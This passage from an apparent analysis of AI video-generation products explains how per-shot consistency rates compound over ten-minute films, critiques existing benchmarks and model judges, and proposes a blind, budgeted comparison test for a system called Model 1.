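Besides, these votes compare models, but much of a long video's quality comes from the software around the model. Two services could use Seedance 2.5 and produce very different ten-minute videos because only one of them tracks what Dana is wearing.

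Hands-on reviewers can test continuity more directly. 智东西 prompted MAGI-2 for a 30-second clip of an astronaut on a video call with her daughter on Earth, with several actions in a set order. The framing changed several times, but the astronaut's blue suit and arm patch stayed the same, as did the red sticker on the girl's forehead and a baby photo held by a wooden peg.

Those small details are a good test, and better than a general impression of quality. But one success may be luck.

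### Consistency over one hundred shots

Even if a model gets most shots right, few of its long videos may be flawless. Suppose each of the 100 shots in the plumbing firm's film has a 98% chance of being consistent with the rest, and failures are independent. The chance that the film has no inconsistent shots would be 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. The average film would have two inconsistent shots, and about a third of films would have three or more.

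| Chance that each shot is consistent | No faults in 10 shots | No faults in 100 shots | Average faults in 100 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A one-minute test with ten shots could therefore overstate a system's reliability on longer videos. A system that produced fault-free videos in 82% of those tests would do so for only 13% of ten-minute films. For half of the ten-minute films to have no faults, each shot would need a success rate of about 99.3%.

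Published systems fall well short of that. In the ten-minute A²RD test, 84% of clips had no obvious inconsistency in their setting. With 80 clips per video, fewer than one video in a million would be free of these inconsistencies if failures were independent.

In practice, failures aren't independent. If the system stores a wrong picture of Dana's jacket, it may repeat the mistake in every shot that uses the picture. Suppose the 100 shots fall into ten groups of ten, and the shots in each group either all work or all fail. With the same 98% success rate, about 82% of films would have no faults, but the rest would each have at least ten wrong shots.

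A per-shot score of 98% could describe two different products, one that makes a couple of small errors in most films and one that occasionally produces a very bad film. The first might suit a firm that can replace single shots, while the second might suit a firm that is willing to throw out a bad film and start again. Testers should therefore report results for whole videos as well as the per-shot average.

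They also need a rule for counting errors. If Dana's jacket turns green in shot 40 and stays green to the end, that could count as one error or as 61, one for each shot. Viewers would probably notice the change once and then get used to it, so counting changes seems closer to what they experience. But if the jacket is part of a firm's navy uniform, the number of wrong shots matters more to the firm, because it has to fix all 61.

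### Tests designed for longer videos

Researchers have started to build tests for these problems, but most, like the one in *CaT-Movie*, use videos no longer than a minute. Do and colleagues' test of A²RD is closer to Model 1's task, but it included only ten videos that were ten minutes long. Each video had many clips, but clips from the same story share characters, places and reference images, so a few unusually easy or difficult stories could change the averages a lot.

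Using a model as the judge adds more uncertainty. It agreed with the researchers' own checks 80% of the time, but if a fifth of the clips had faults, a judge that passed every clip would also be right 80% of the time. To trust an automatic judge, we need to know how many faults it misses and how many good clips it rejects. The study's human ratings don't provide these numbers because they covered one-minute videos.

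HiDream has proposed a scheme called CHATS for testing video agents. It covers consistency, understanding of the user's intent, completeness of picture and sound, timeline and story, and how reliably the agent generates a result. The list is sensible, but HiDream developed it from R1's trial period, so it may emphasize what R1 does well. An outside group would have to apply it to several products before anyone could use the scores to compare them.

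### A fair test of Model 1

Model 1 has no known independent test or ranking as of early December 2026. Cybernews reviewed VideoGen before the model came out, so the review's findings apply only to the older product. A small team could run a useful first test for the price of a modest video production.

The team could compare Model 1 with Higgsfield, vivago R1 and a simple baseline. For the baseline, a general language model would write a shot plan, and the team would generate the clips with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and join them. If Model 1 couldn't beat this baseline, customers would have little reason to pay extra for it. R1 would need two runs to make a ten-minute video, and the test would include the join between them.

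Twenty prompts would be enough for a first test. People with no connection to the companies should write them and keep them private until the test. Half could be short and casual, like the plumbing firm's two-sentence prompt. The others could test continuity with long absences, stained clothes and reversed camera angles. Every system would get the same reference images.

Each system would also get the same budget, perhaps $200 per prompt, to cover planning, sound and failed attempts. The team would save the first complete video, to show what a casual user would get, and the best one it could make within the budget, to show what a patient user would get. Manual editing should also have a time limit, because a skilled editor with enough time can hide almost any fault.

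Viewers would then watch the videos from beginning to end without knowing which system made them. The team would remove watermarks and export everything at the same resolution. Three viewers per video could press a key whenever something looked wrong, and afterwards write down the story in a few sentences. If their accounts were very different, the video probably failed to tell a story, even if it looked good.

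With four systems and two versions of each video, the test would require 160 videos and 80 hours of viewing. Generating the videos would cost at most $16,000. The team could reduce the viewing time and cost by starting with only Model 1 and the baseline.

Twenty prompts are too few to detect small differences in preference. If two systems were equally good, one would still win 14 or more of the 20 comparisons fairly often, so a result would have to be at least about 15 to 5 to be convincing. Counting faults gives more information. If one system averaged two faults per video and another four, 20 videos would probably be enough to show the difference.

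The team should publish all the videos, including the failures, along with the prompts, dates, settings and costs. The dates matter especially for VideoGen, because its quality tiers can switch to new models.
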